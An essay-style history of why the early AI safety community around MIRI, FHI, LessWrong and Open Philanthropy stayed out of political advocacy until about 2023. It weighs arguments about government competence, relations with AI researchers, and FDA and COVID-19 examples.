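# Why the early AI safety community kept out of politics, and how that choice fared

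## The early AI safety community and its distance from politics

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. Organised work on it began in the early 2000s. For most of the next two decades, a small network of researchers, bloggers and donors, based largely around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, supplied much of the field's money, staff and ideas. Many of them thought AI might end human life, but few concluded that they should lobby governments about it. They wrote mathematics, philosophy and blog posts, and until about 2023 they mostly stayed out of campaigns, legislation and elections.

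The community's distance from politics looks odd from outside, and it came to look odd to some insiders too. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, caricatured the conversations of the preceding years. In her caricature, people would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. She also warned that she was describing only what she had seen of a large community, and that things might have looked different in Washington.

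Two overlapping movements made up most of the early AI safety community. The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and devoted itself to better reasoning. Effective altruism (EA), which uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, later became a main source of money and staff for AI safety. People in both movements worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work.

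### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the oldest organisation in the early AI safety community, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Its original aim was to build a very capable AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, but he soon decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to the problem of making such an AI want what its makers intended. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its outreach was aimed at potential alignment researchers, not officials or voters. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it had mostly spent its time on this outreach and on alignment research.

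Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts were used to start LessWrong, a community site that anyone could join. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted and set out to teach the reasoning skills that the research would need, hoping to find and train more researchers. The rationalist community was therefore in part a recruiting ground for a research programme, which helps explain why its members turned to research first.

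The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, along with other questions too large for an ordinary department. His 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the case for AI risk to a general audience. Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that people at the institute increasingly felt that solving the technical problem might not be enough, because someone would still have to get the solution used. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which grew into the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with the philosophy faculty.

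Open Philanthropy eventually provided most of the money. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It started funding AI safety in 2015, and two grants, of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, made it FHI's most important funder.

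It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which Ben Todd and William MacAskill started at Oxford in 2011 to advise people on careers that do a lot of good. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so thousands of graduates heard its view of which AI jobs were worth taking.

Open Philanthropy funded so many of the early AI safety groups that its doubts about politics had wide influence. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post announcing AI as a priority, co-founder Holden Karnofsky listed among the reservations a risk that an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists was distorting the staff's thinking about how much AI mattered. The same worry applies to their thinking about governments.

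### Research, advice and advocacy

The community accepted some kinds of work that bear on policy and avoided others, so it did not ignore government. Much of the later argument about its record is mistaken because people don't distinguish between these kinds of work.

Rival AI developers might skimp on safety in order to finish first, and people can work on this problem in different ways. Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, so that the winner has a safe design to use. Governance researchers study the race itself. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman at FHI, modelled how a winner-takes-all contest could push developers towards haste. Advisers explain such results to ministers or parliamentary committees and set out the options. Advocates try to get one particular option, such as a licensing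 law, adopted through lobbying, publicity or elections.

Open Philanthropy divided the field somewhat differently. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, separated misalignment risks, which concern whether systems do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors respond to the technology. Three years later, Luke Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, including those outside government, that affect how AI turns out for society. Muehlhauser divided the work into research and "practice and influence", and the second category is broad enough to include both briefings and lobbying campaigns.

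In practice the network was comfortable with research and fairly comfortable with giving advice, neither of which required anyone to demand a law. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the UK Parliament invited to present. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology. Open Philanthropy paid for training and advice through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and through the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

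The example Muehlhauser chose as an inspiration illustrates what the funder admired. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped to draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the arsenal. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser's account describes experts and two receptive senators, but no public campaign. It also shows how easily advice can become advocacy. Within a year, Carter went from research to briefing senators to helping to draft legislation, and drafting a bill you hope will pass is advocacy by most definitions.

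Charity law also explains a little of the community's distance from politics. MIRI noted in 2024 that its tax status somewhat limited its policy work, and 80,000 Hours cannot recommend particular parties or candidates. But charity law can't be the main explanation, because American charities are allowed to do some lobbying, and other nonprofits in the same network ran campaigns when they wanted to.

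### Four reasons for staying away

People who opposed advocacy tended to give their reasons in a bundle. It helps to pull the bundle apart into four claims:

- Governments are incompetent on AI. Officials do not understand the technology, so their rules will miss the danger.
- Once governments wake up to AI, nobody outside can steer them. A ministry that hears how powerful AI could become may decide to build it first, whatever the people who raised the alarm had in mind.
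- It is too early to know what to ask for. The field has no policy that it can confidently call good.
- Asking does harm. A campaign may bring on bad rules, or turn AI researchers against the whole subject, even if it fails.

A person can hold one of these objections to political work without holding the others. Someone might think officials are capable but have no law to propose, or have an excellent law in mind but expect a legislature to mangle it. The objections also call for different behaviour. If officials are ignorant, the obvious response is to teach them or work alongside them. If nobody knows what to ask for, the remedy is more research, and the objection should no longer apply once that research succeeds. A person who thinks that asking is itself harmful has a reason to keep quiet even with a good policy in hand.

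Karnofsky's 2016 post argued that it was too early to regulate AI and that asking for regulation could do harm. Karnofsky thought regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or worse, since it might slow down systems that were doing a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. People whom Open Philanthropy paid to think about the misuse of AI would also have an incentive to seek attention for their subject, and that attention could bring bad regulation closer. Karnofsky still saw a role for the funder in policy. He thought there had already been enough publicity to make premature regulation "a live risk", so he was interested in funding institutions that would work out in public whether and when governments should step in. That plan assumes that officials can follow a good analysis and might act on it.

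By 2020 the emphasis had shifted further towards not knowing. Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser's name for this predicament was "sign uncertainty": not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, which is a separate matter from not knowing whether anyone can reach it. The yardstick was the effect on transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and hardly any proposal had a clear sign by that measure. Alexander Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, later gave the same account of the early years. They recalled few obvious interventions, and therefore a focus on academic research, new institutions and training. (They lead the organisation whose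 choices they are explaining, but the posts from 2016 and 2020 bear them out.)

MIRI had a different reason, closer to the doubt about steering. Its leaders thought the world needed an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work, but that such an agreement would clearly be hard to reach and enforce. MIRI wrote in 2024 that until recently it had placed much more hope in finding a technical way to stop the spread of AGI. Its doubt was about what governments could achieve together, and someone could share it while thinking well of individual officials.

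Grace collected the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI down. One was the incompetence of regulators, who were said to be ignorant about advanced AI, partly because it did not exist yet and everyone was ignorant about it. Grace had also heard that restraint in America would give the lead to someone less careful, and that pushing for slower progress would betray friends who worked at AI companies. Some motives were less principled. People liked technology and hated to sound like Luddites, or they found conflict unpleasant. The collection is good evidence that these ideas circulated, but it does not show how many people believed each one.

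None of the writers above endorsed all four claims, and probably few people did. But many shared the conclusion, and it could harden into a social norm. A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a LessWrong post, remembered very strong cultural pressure against policy advocacy, and wondered how things would have gone if the field had attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians". This is one person's memory, offered during an argument, but it suggests that temperament partly explains the distance from politics that was credited to the four claims.

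### People who asked anyway

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In July 2015 it organised an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The institute counted 20,171 eventual signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The idea came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). The letter was clearly advocacy, but it concerned weapons, and a person could sign it while thinking it far too early to regulate AGI.

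In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened civilisation and that they should regulate it before disaster struck. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, also worked on AI policy during these years and published a survey of AGI projects in 2017 with policy questions in mind.

### From the Singularity Institute to ChatGPT

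| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| About 2003 | The institute turns to alignment |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky moves to LessWrong |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours starts; FHI holds its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind speaks |
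| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts work on AI safety; the Future of Life Institute releases its letter on autonomous weapons |
| 2016 | Karnofsky makes AI a priority for Open Philanthropy and advises caution about regulation |
| 2017 | Dafoe sets up FHI's governance programme; Carrick Flynn, also at FHI, argues that the field must untangle its questions before it can absorb many more people; Musk calls for regulation |
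| 2020 | MIRI's Nate Soares writes that the research push it began in 2017 has "largely failed"; Muehlhauser describes sign uncertainty |
| 2021 | The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford University |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, months before the first large public campaigns on AI risk |

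## Avoiding partisan argument and conflict with AI researchers

People who worried about AI feared that a campaign would turn AI researchers against the whole subject of safety. They were partly afraid of damaging friendships, since many of them knew and liked the people building AI and hoped to persuade them. Campaigning was also unattractive to the rationalist community because its best-known writers had been warning each other since 2007 that political argument makes people stupid.

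### The norm against political argument

Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007. The essay argues that humans evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed, so people today argue about the minimum wage as though their lives depended on it. Once they pick a side, they treat arguments as soldiers. They defend every argument that helps their side, and conceding a point feels like treason. Yudkowsky thought this happened even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their work.

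Yudkowsky took his example from AI research. Researchers in nonmonotonic reasoning, the study of conclusions that new information can overturn, had a standard puzzle: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky complained that this would distract readers from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He advised people making a point about science or rationality not to take their examples from contemporary politics, and to talk about Louis XVI if they had to use politics.

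This is narrow advice, mostly about how to teach. Yudkowsky called politics an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality, and he denied that he wanted readers to be apolitical. He thought a writer whose real subject was an attempt to ban evolution from schools should discuss it, but without blaming the entire Republican Party. The essay contains nothing about lobbying, and someone could follow all of its advice while drafting AI bills full-time.

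The slogan spread further than its qualifications. When LessWrong reran the essay in 2011, the advice in the accompanying summary began "If you must talk about politics". That still referred to teaching rationality, but it sounds more like a warning about politics than a tip about choosing examples. Gene Healy, a newspaper columnist from the libertarian Cato Institute, went much further and cited Yudkowsky to support the view that politics makes us worse. A LessWrong member reported the column in *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*. Other members challenged the slogan. One published a post titled "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer" in January 2012, and another asked in 2019 whether the phrase had itself been a mind-killer.

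A norm about conversation could keep people out of lobbying, probably because they get little practice at politics. People who avoid current politics for years don't learn how a committee works or which officials matter, and newcomers who enjoy politics may go elsewhere. This is a conjecture, and the essay can't have been the only cause, but it would explain why the community did little political work even though the essay's advice permitted it.

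### Pulling the rope sideways

Later in 2007 Hanson gave the same readers advice about policy in *Policy Tug-O-War*. He asked them to imagine every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate covers very few of these dimensions. Hanson cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension could explain 85% of the variation in US congressional votes. He compared familiar disputes, such as higher or lower taxes and more or less regulation, to ropes in a tug-of-war. Most people who enter politics pick up a rope and pull, largely to show their side that they are loyal.

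Hanson recommended pulling the ropes sideways, for two reasons. Few people will bother to resist a sideways pull, because it doesn't threaten either team. And few will have thought about the question before, so a careful person has a decent chance of finding a real improvement. On questions the teams already fight over, that person should have little confidence of knowing better than everybody else. In his example, you probably don't know whether taxes should be higher or lower, but you might find a better way to raise the same amount, such as basing this year's tax on last year's income. Hanson admitted that such ideas attract less support and attention, and that both sides will suspect anyone who proposes them of disloyalty.

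Hanson was telling people how to improve policy, so it would be odd to read his advice as a call to leave it alone. The idea lasted, and the LessWrong post *Pulling the Rope Sideways* described it as an inspiring slogan for achieving policy change. Hanson returned to it in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, where he urged pundits to take positions perpendicular to the usual political values.

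Before 2023 hardly any politician had a position on AGI, so there was no established political dispute over it to avoid. By Hanson's reasoning, this should have been an unusually good time to propose something. But "more versus less regulation" was one of the disputes he named, and a public campaign to regulate AI would have invited everyone to take sides on that question, whatever the details of the bill. His advice therefore favours early, quiet and technical proposals, which is roughly the kind of work the community's governance researchers came to prefer.

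The argument also has a weakness that matters a lot for AI. Hanson expected little resistance to a sideways pull because most people care about the main partisan disputes. But companies care about their costs, so a rule that forces a developer to delay a product will meet opposition even if it isn't a partisan issue. Staying nonpartisan would therefore have protected AI safety advocates from only some of their possible opponents.

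### Libertarian leanings

The LessWrong commenter who blamed "Bay Area libertarians" for the pressure against advocacy had a simpler explanation. If the community's leading voices disliked government in general, their arguments about AI might just have reflected that dislike.

Scott Alexander's libertarian leanings affected how he felt about one proposal to regulate AI, but they didn't decide his position. Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and was one of the most widely read rationalists, called himself a "sort-of-libertarian" while discussing AI regulation in 2022. He said he hated the idea of a rule that would let only three large companies do AGI research, slowly and carefully. But he added that he was also a sort-of-utilitarian, and would swallow his pride and go along with the rule if that was what it took.

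Other cases look more like detachment than libertarianism. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Long-dreaded politics post* that Yudkowsky saw the American general election as a meaningless popularity contest between Kang and Kodos, the interchangeable aliens who run for president in *The Simpsons*. Aaronson strongly disagreed and found the choice between Democrats and Republicans easy. A doctrinaire libertarian also wouldn't say, as Hanson did, that you should have little confidence about whether taxes should be higher or lower.

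The libertarian explanation also doesn't fit some of what people did. People who expect governments to do damage have a good reason to lobby against bad laws, and libertarians have founded think tanks to do so. MIRI's leaders thought an international halt was necessary, which would require far more state power than most of the regulations under discussion. Open Philanthropy spent money on helping officials understand AI. The libertarian views are also those of a few prominent people, whose readers may not share their politics. Libertarian sympathies probably made some people slower to think of legislation and quicker to accept arguments against it, but they are unlikely to explain the whole aversion, because one of the most popular arguments against advocacy had nothing to do with the size of the state.

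### The case for keeping researchers on side

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and whom Grace quotes, thought that trying to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because voters, politicians and businesses all like scientific research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see safety people as enemies, weirdos or Luddites. Larks, who reviewed AI safety charities for donors, gave a similar warning.

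Byrnes's prediction that regulation would fail is the weaker part of his argument, because governments have restricted plenty of research that promised jobs and cures. Grace listed nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. Alexander, who was arguing for caution about regulation, conceded that Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. These cases show that public enthusiasm for science is not enough to defeat a regulation, though they don't show that AI would have gone the same way.

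The prediction about enemies is more plausible, and Byrnes described in detail how it would come true. If a worried person tells an AI researcher to stop hastening the apocalypse, the researcher takes offence, decides the argument is stupid, and leaves. The researcher is then less likely to listen when somebody else offers a better argument. Byrnes wanted to treat such researchers as future allies, and to win them over with patient explanation and with research that made the case for danger more rigorous. He would have been glad to see top AGI researchers stop, at least until safety work caught up, but he didn't think asking them directly was a good way to achieve this. He also worried that a movement that sabotages its enemies would attract people who enjoy sabotage.

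Most of this is advice about manners, such as not insulting researchers or interfering with their work. To extend it to a polite bill that many of them might support, Byrnes also needs to claim that researchers would take any attempt to regulate them as an attack.

Alexander made the fuller strategic case in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* in August 2022. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety was like this. People who feared AI companies had helped to found and fund several of them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been an early believer in AI risk and written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer way to build AI, and some of its safety researchers then left to start Anthropic,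 which raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists by Alexander's account.

Alexander thought that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt those whose people could be shamed, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders had second thoughts, or their staff complained and quit, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, like Facebook and Salesforce. Using made-up dates, he asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to do so in 2044. OpenAI would probably try whatever safety measures existed by then, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. But Alexander acknowledged that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might be worth more than having a more careful company get there first.

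A fight would also put the benefits of the existing alliance at risk. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. They were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and might later help to draft regulation. Outside the companies, students, academics and open-source programmers ranged from neutral to positive about safety. Alexander feared that a fight would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. He thought the case for "betraying" the companies was "pretty slim".

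All this is a better argument against shaming than against legislation. A boycott or a campaign of disapproval affects only those willing to listen, but a law applies to Facebook as well. Alexander seems to have seen the difference, because the same post contains several ideas for regulation. Safety advocates might join a coalition with labour unions, privacy campaigners and conservatives who distrust technology. They might support limits on training data, government-backed safety standards, or rules that the big companies would welcome for crushing their smaller rivals. His main worry about all of these was that American rules don't bind China, but he later became less worried about that too. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critical reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Alexander came to argue that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2% to training costs,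 while the United States had about ten times China's computing power.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that Alexander had missed another reason for the alliance, which was that safety researchers and AI developers mostly wanted the same future. Both hoped for a technological utopia and thought AGI was the best tool for building it, and they disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make AGI share human values. Heninger reused the fossil fuel comparison to explain this. He wrote that most environmentalists don't think fossil fuels will be an important part of a good future, while safety researchers were more like the minority who want cleaner coal and pipelines that leak less. It would not be surprising, in his view, if someone from that minority founded a fracking company.

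Heninger's point is a reason to be a little more skeptical of the strategic arguments. If safety people already wanted AGI and liked the people making it, they had reasons to find the case for staying friends persuasive whether or not it was right.

### Grace's reply

Grace objected first to the language. In game theory, to defect is to stop cooperating for your own advantage, and people in the community had started calling any push for slower AI a defection against their friends in the laboratories. Grace thought this got the morality backwards, because AI researchers have no right to endanger the world, so asking them for caution doesn't deprive them of anything they are owed. It is strange to call an arrangement cooperative if the safety side must hide what it wants while the other side keeps building the dangerous thing.

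Grace accepted that the researchers might still react badly, but then the honest description of the worry is "we might get punished", which doesn't imply having done wrong. The distinction matters because the two worries call for different responses. If speaking up is a betrayal, a decent person rules it out without weighing the consequences. If it only risks punishment, you can ask how likely and how severe the punishment would be, and weigh that against the value of slowing AI development. Grace added that talk of betrayal could itself cause the hostility people feared. Someone who says "I'm cheating on my partner" every time they go to see friends may hurt their partner, even though seeing friends is harmless.

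She also thought that caution was in the researchers' own interest. They don't want to destroy the world, and many of them already agreed that AI could be very dangerous. A rule that bound every laboratory might even suit a researcher who would like to slow down but fears that competitors won't. (This last point goes a little beyond what Grace wrote, but it follows naturally from it.)

Even if a push for regulation from the AI safety community would look like a betrayal of AI researchers, many people outside that community also have a stake in surviving, and they could ask for regulation without betraying anyone. Grace considered it a huge oversight to dismiss a whole class of policies because one small group was badly placed to ask for them. This seems right, but few outsiders knew the arguments before 2023, so somebody from the community would have had to tell them, and AI researchers might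 have resented that as well.

Grace also questioned the assumption that a careful developer must keep up with a careless one. She built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities raises a developer's chance of finishing first, and a share of each developer's safety work also protects the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and switching entirely to safety cuts your chance of winning from 50% to nothing. AGI that doesn't share human values has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely than you to waste a good outcome. In the model you still do best by putting everything into safety, although many people would say that you should race. This is because half of your safety work carries over to the rival, and it is better for a fairly safe rival to win than for you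 to win unsafely.

The result depends heavily on that figure of one half. If the rival ignores your safety research, as Alexander feared Facebook would, much of the benefit disappears. Grace called the models flawed and said the answer was sensitive to many of the numbers. Even so, the models are a fair reply to anyone who thinks that slowing the careful companies obviously makes everyone less safe.

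### What AI researchers thought

Grace had survey evidence on part of the question of how hostile researchers would have been. At the end of 2022 she reported that the median machine-learning researcher in the survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%, and that about half of the respondents were more pessimistic than she was. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession sees people who worry about AI as cranks. Byrnes and Alexander were afraid of offending researchers who, judging by the survey, partly agreed with them.

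The survey is evidence against the claim that researchers would find the concern itself absurd, but it is little evidence of how they would react to regulation such as a licensing law. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still oppose government involvement, perhaps because they expect the rules to be useless or because they value the likely benefits more. The respondents thought that large gains from AI were much more likely than the harms. People who answer a survey about the future of AI may also be more interested in its risks than colleagues who ignore the invitation.

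Some AI researchers reacted badly to proposed regulation. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, attacked proposals to control the most capable models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His targets included the European Parliament's version of the EU AI Act and the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed standards for developing and deploying such models. Howard accepted that nobody knew what AI might turn out to be capable of and that things might go wrong, and he asked for openness, humility and broad consultation. He opposed a particular kind of law but was willing to discuss the risk, a much milder response than the permanent enmity Byrnes predicted. One essay isn't enough to establish how common either attitude was, and the industry's later campaign against AI bills is better evidence about companies than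 about the researchers who work for them.

The clearest account of safety advocates making an enemy involves rudeness, not regulation. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the safety researcher Andrew Critch recalled that he used to find the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thoughtful and reasonable. LeCun had argued that well-codified laws would be crucial to making AI safe, and Critch often agreed. But between roughly 2015 and 2020, Critch wrote, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. Critch thought LeCun's public statements about AI risk had since become much worse, held many of those advocates partly responsible, and regretted not objecting sooner.

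We can't know whether politeness would have kept LeCun friendly, since he may have had other reasons for his views. But if Critch is right, mostly avoiding politics did not stop the early AI safety community from alienating one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, who had thought that laws were important. The later post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* distinguishes conflict, which two parties can work through to their mutual benefit, from enmity, which makes them stop looking for a solution. That distinction would have helped here, because asking for a law creates conflict with people who don't want it, but whether it also creates enmity depends a lot on how you ask.

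Some people in the community lost patience with the alliance after ChatGPT came out. One commenter on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the leading companies as the real danger. Others replied to such criticism that the ties had been useful, because campaigners could now point out that the heads of the companies took the risk seriously. Alexander had cited an earlier post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, as an example of the community questioning its own restraint. A year after writing it, its author thought people had rejected the idea for some good reasons and for many that now looked "pretty dumb". Instead of a general slowdown, the author now wanted a rule that AI researchers could support without feeling betrayed, requiring new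 systems to be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can understand how they work.

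## What drug regulation and COVID-19 were taken to show about governments

Even with the goodwill of AI researchers, a good AI law would have needed people in government who could write and enforce it, and many rationalists doubted that there were any. Governments had hardly regulated advanced AI before 2023, so the doubters reasoned from other fields, especially medicine. Their favourite example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug in America. In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic became another example.

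Most complaints about the FDA were that it is too cautious. This is a slightly odd reason for pessimism about AI safety, since people who fear a technology might welcome an agency known for delaying new ones. Whether the FDA's record counts for or against regulating AI depends on why the agency is so cautious.

### Infant nutrition and the FDA

Some newborns can't digest food, so hospitals keep them alive by feeding them through a vein. For decades the standard American fluid got its fat from soybean oil. Many babies who depended on it developed liver disease, and some of them died or needed transplants. European hospitals also had Omegaven, a fluid based on fish oil, which American hospitals could not freely buy until 2018.

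Yudkowsky made the infant fish oil case central to his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, about how institutions can keep doing harm that nobody in them wants. Alexander used it in *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab* (2021), an essay arguing that the FDA is much too strict. He got several details wrong and corrected them in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. The corrected version relies mainly on a speech by Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital who did most to win approval for Omegaven.

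Gura became involved in 2002, when the hospital had to feed a child who was allergic to soy. She heard about Omegaven from a nutritionist who went to European conferences, asked the FDA for permission to import it, and had an answer within 48 hours. Colleagues were studying the liver disease in rodents, and when Gura gave them her leftover Omegaven, it prevented the disease. Few people outside the team believed the result. The researchers wrote almost twenty grant proposals, and reviewers kept saying that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame. In 2004 the team tried Omegaven on a baby called Charlie, who was likely to die of liver disease, and he recovered.

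After that, the hospital asked the FDA for permission one patient at a time, and the FDA kept granting it. In 2006 the agency even paid for a small randomised trial, which by Alexander's account found that Omegaven cut deaths by a factor of four. The trial was too small to persuade other doctors, but the Boston team was convinced and refused to run a larger one because they expected babies in the control group to die. A trial in Hong Kong ran into trouble when parents worked out what was going on and demanded the fish oil. In a petition to the White House, *Fast Track Approval Of The Drug Omagaven*, J.A. (2013) complained that the FDA wanted a controlled study and the Boston surgeon Mark Puder would not do one.

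The FDA also does not normally approve a drug until a company applies, and Fresenius, which made Omegaven, saw little profit in an expensive application for a cheap product that treated a rare disease. Gura's team started what she called a "media war" to persuade the company to apply. Fresenius applied in 2012, and the FDA approved Omegaven in July 2018, fourteen years after Charlie's treatment.

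Alexander blames this on the job the public has given FDA officials, whom he considers smart and caring. If they approve a drug that hurts someone, politicians and journalists demand that officials be punished, but hardly anybody notices when they delay a drug that would have saved someone, because the people who die rarely know what they missed. Officials therefore have every reason to ask for one more study. The law also makes a new treatment illegal until somebody spends about ten years and millions or even billions of dollars getting it approved.

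Yudkowsky's explanation is broader. He thought that decision-makers often gain nothing from deciding well, that some systems are stuck because no participant can improve them alone, and that decision-makers cannot tell a true warning from all the false ones. He compared this last problem to the market for used cars, where an honest seller has no way to prove that the car is sound. A campaigner with a correct warning about AGI would face a similar problem, because legislators hear every week from people who sound just as certain about something else.

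### How many babies died

Alexander estimated that "hundreds to thousands" of babies died because of the delay, but he didn't show a calculation. Yudkowsky quoted figures from a popular diet book, in which 3 of 42 babies on fish oil died (about 7%), compared with 12 of 49 on soybean oil (about 24%). Alexander described the condition as having a few hundred cases nationwide. If that means 300 new cases a year, the difference in death rates comes to about 50 deaths a year, or roughly 260 to 520 over a delay of five to ten years. Hundreds of deaths is therefore believable, but thousands would require more cases or a longer delay.

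Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that no baby received Omegaven before it was approved, but some did. According to Texas Children's (2018), that hospital and Boston Children's had been giving it to babies for over a decade under special permission. Doctors elsewhere could also seek permission, but the FDA required them to submit an investigational drug application.

The medical evidence was also weaker than the bloggers' anger suggests. In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), FDA staff explained that they had looked at two single-hospital studies comparing babies on Omegaven with the records of babies who had received soybean oil. Neither study could show that Omegaven was better, or even no worse. The agency approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for babies who already had the liver disease, and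 noted that no one had shown that it prevents the disease. The weak evidence makes any count of deaths uncertain. It also makes the wait harder to defend, because the agency eventually approved Omegaven without the large trial whose absence had delayed approval.

The blogger Kevin Drum thought the story was unfair to the FDA, since Gura had praised the agency and criticised almost everyone else. In *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*, Alexander conceded that the delay was five to ten years, depending on when you think enough people knew, and not the twenty he had claimed. But he defended his main point with a thought experiment about a "False Data Administration" that must approve every news story before publication. A reporter who finds lead in a city's water might get friendly help from the agency's staff at every step, and the city would still find out ten years late.

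Drum seems right about the staff and Alexander about the approval process. Both points matter for AI, because a government could staff a new AI agency with excellent people and still get bad results if it punished them for only one kind of mistake.

One case can't show how the FDA performs in general, and Alexander's claim that it does this sort of thing "every hour of every single day" is rhetoric. A cost-benefit analysis by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat gave him somewhat better support. By his summary, it found the agency too conservative overall but perhaps too permissive for a few diseases.

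### Tests, vaccines and lockdowns

By the time Alexander wrote about fish oil, COVID-19 had brought the FDA much more criticism. He wrote that American laboratories had working tests before the virus reached the country. Once the government declared a public health emergency, the FDA forbade laboratories to use tests that it had not authorised. For a while, samples had to go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) headquarters in Atlanta. The CDC then sent out a kit with a faulty component, but a laboratory that replaced the component no longer had an authorised test. By 1 March 2020, according to Alexander, the United States had carried out 459 tests and South Korea 65,000. In Seattle, Helen Chu found the virus by testing samples from a flu study, and officials made her stop because her laboratory lacked approval.

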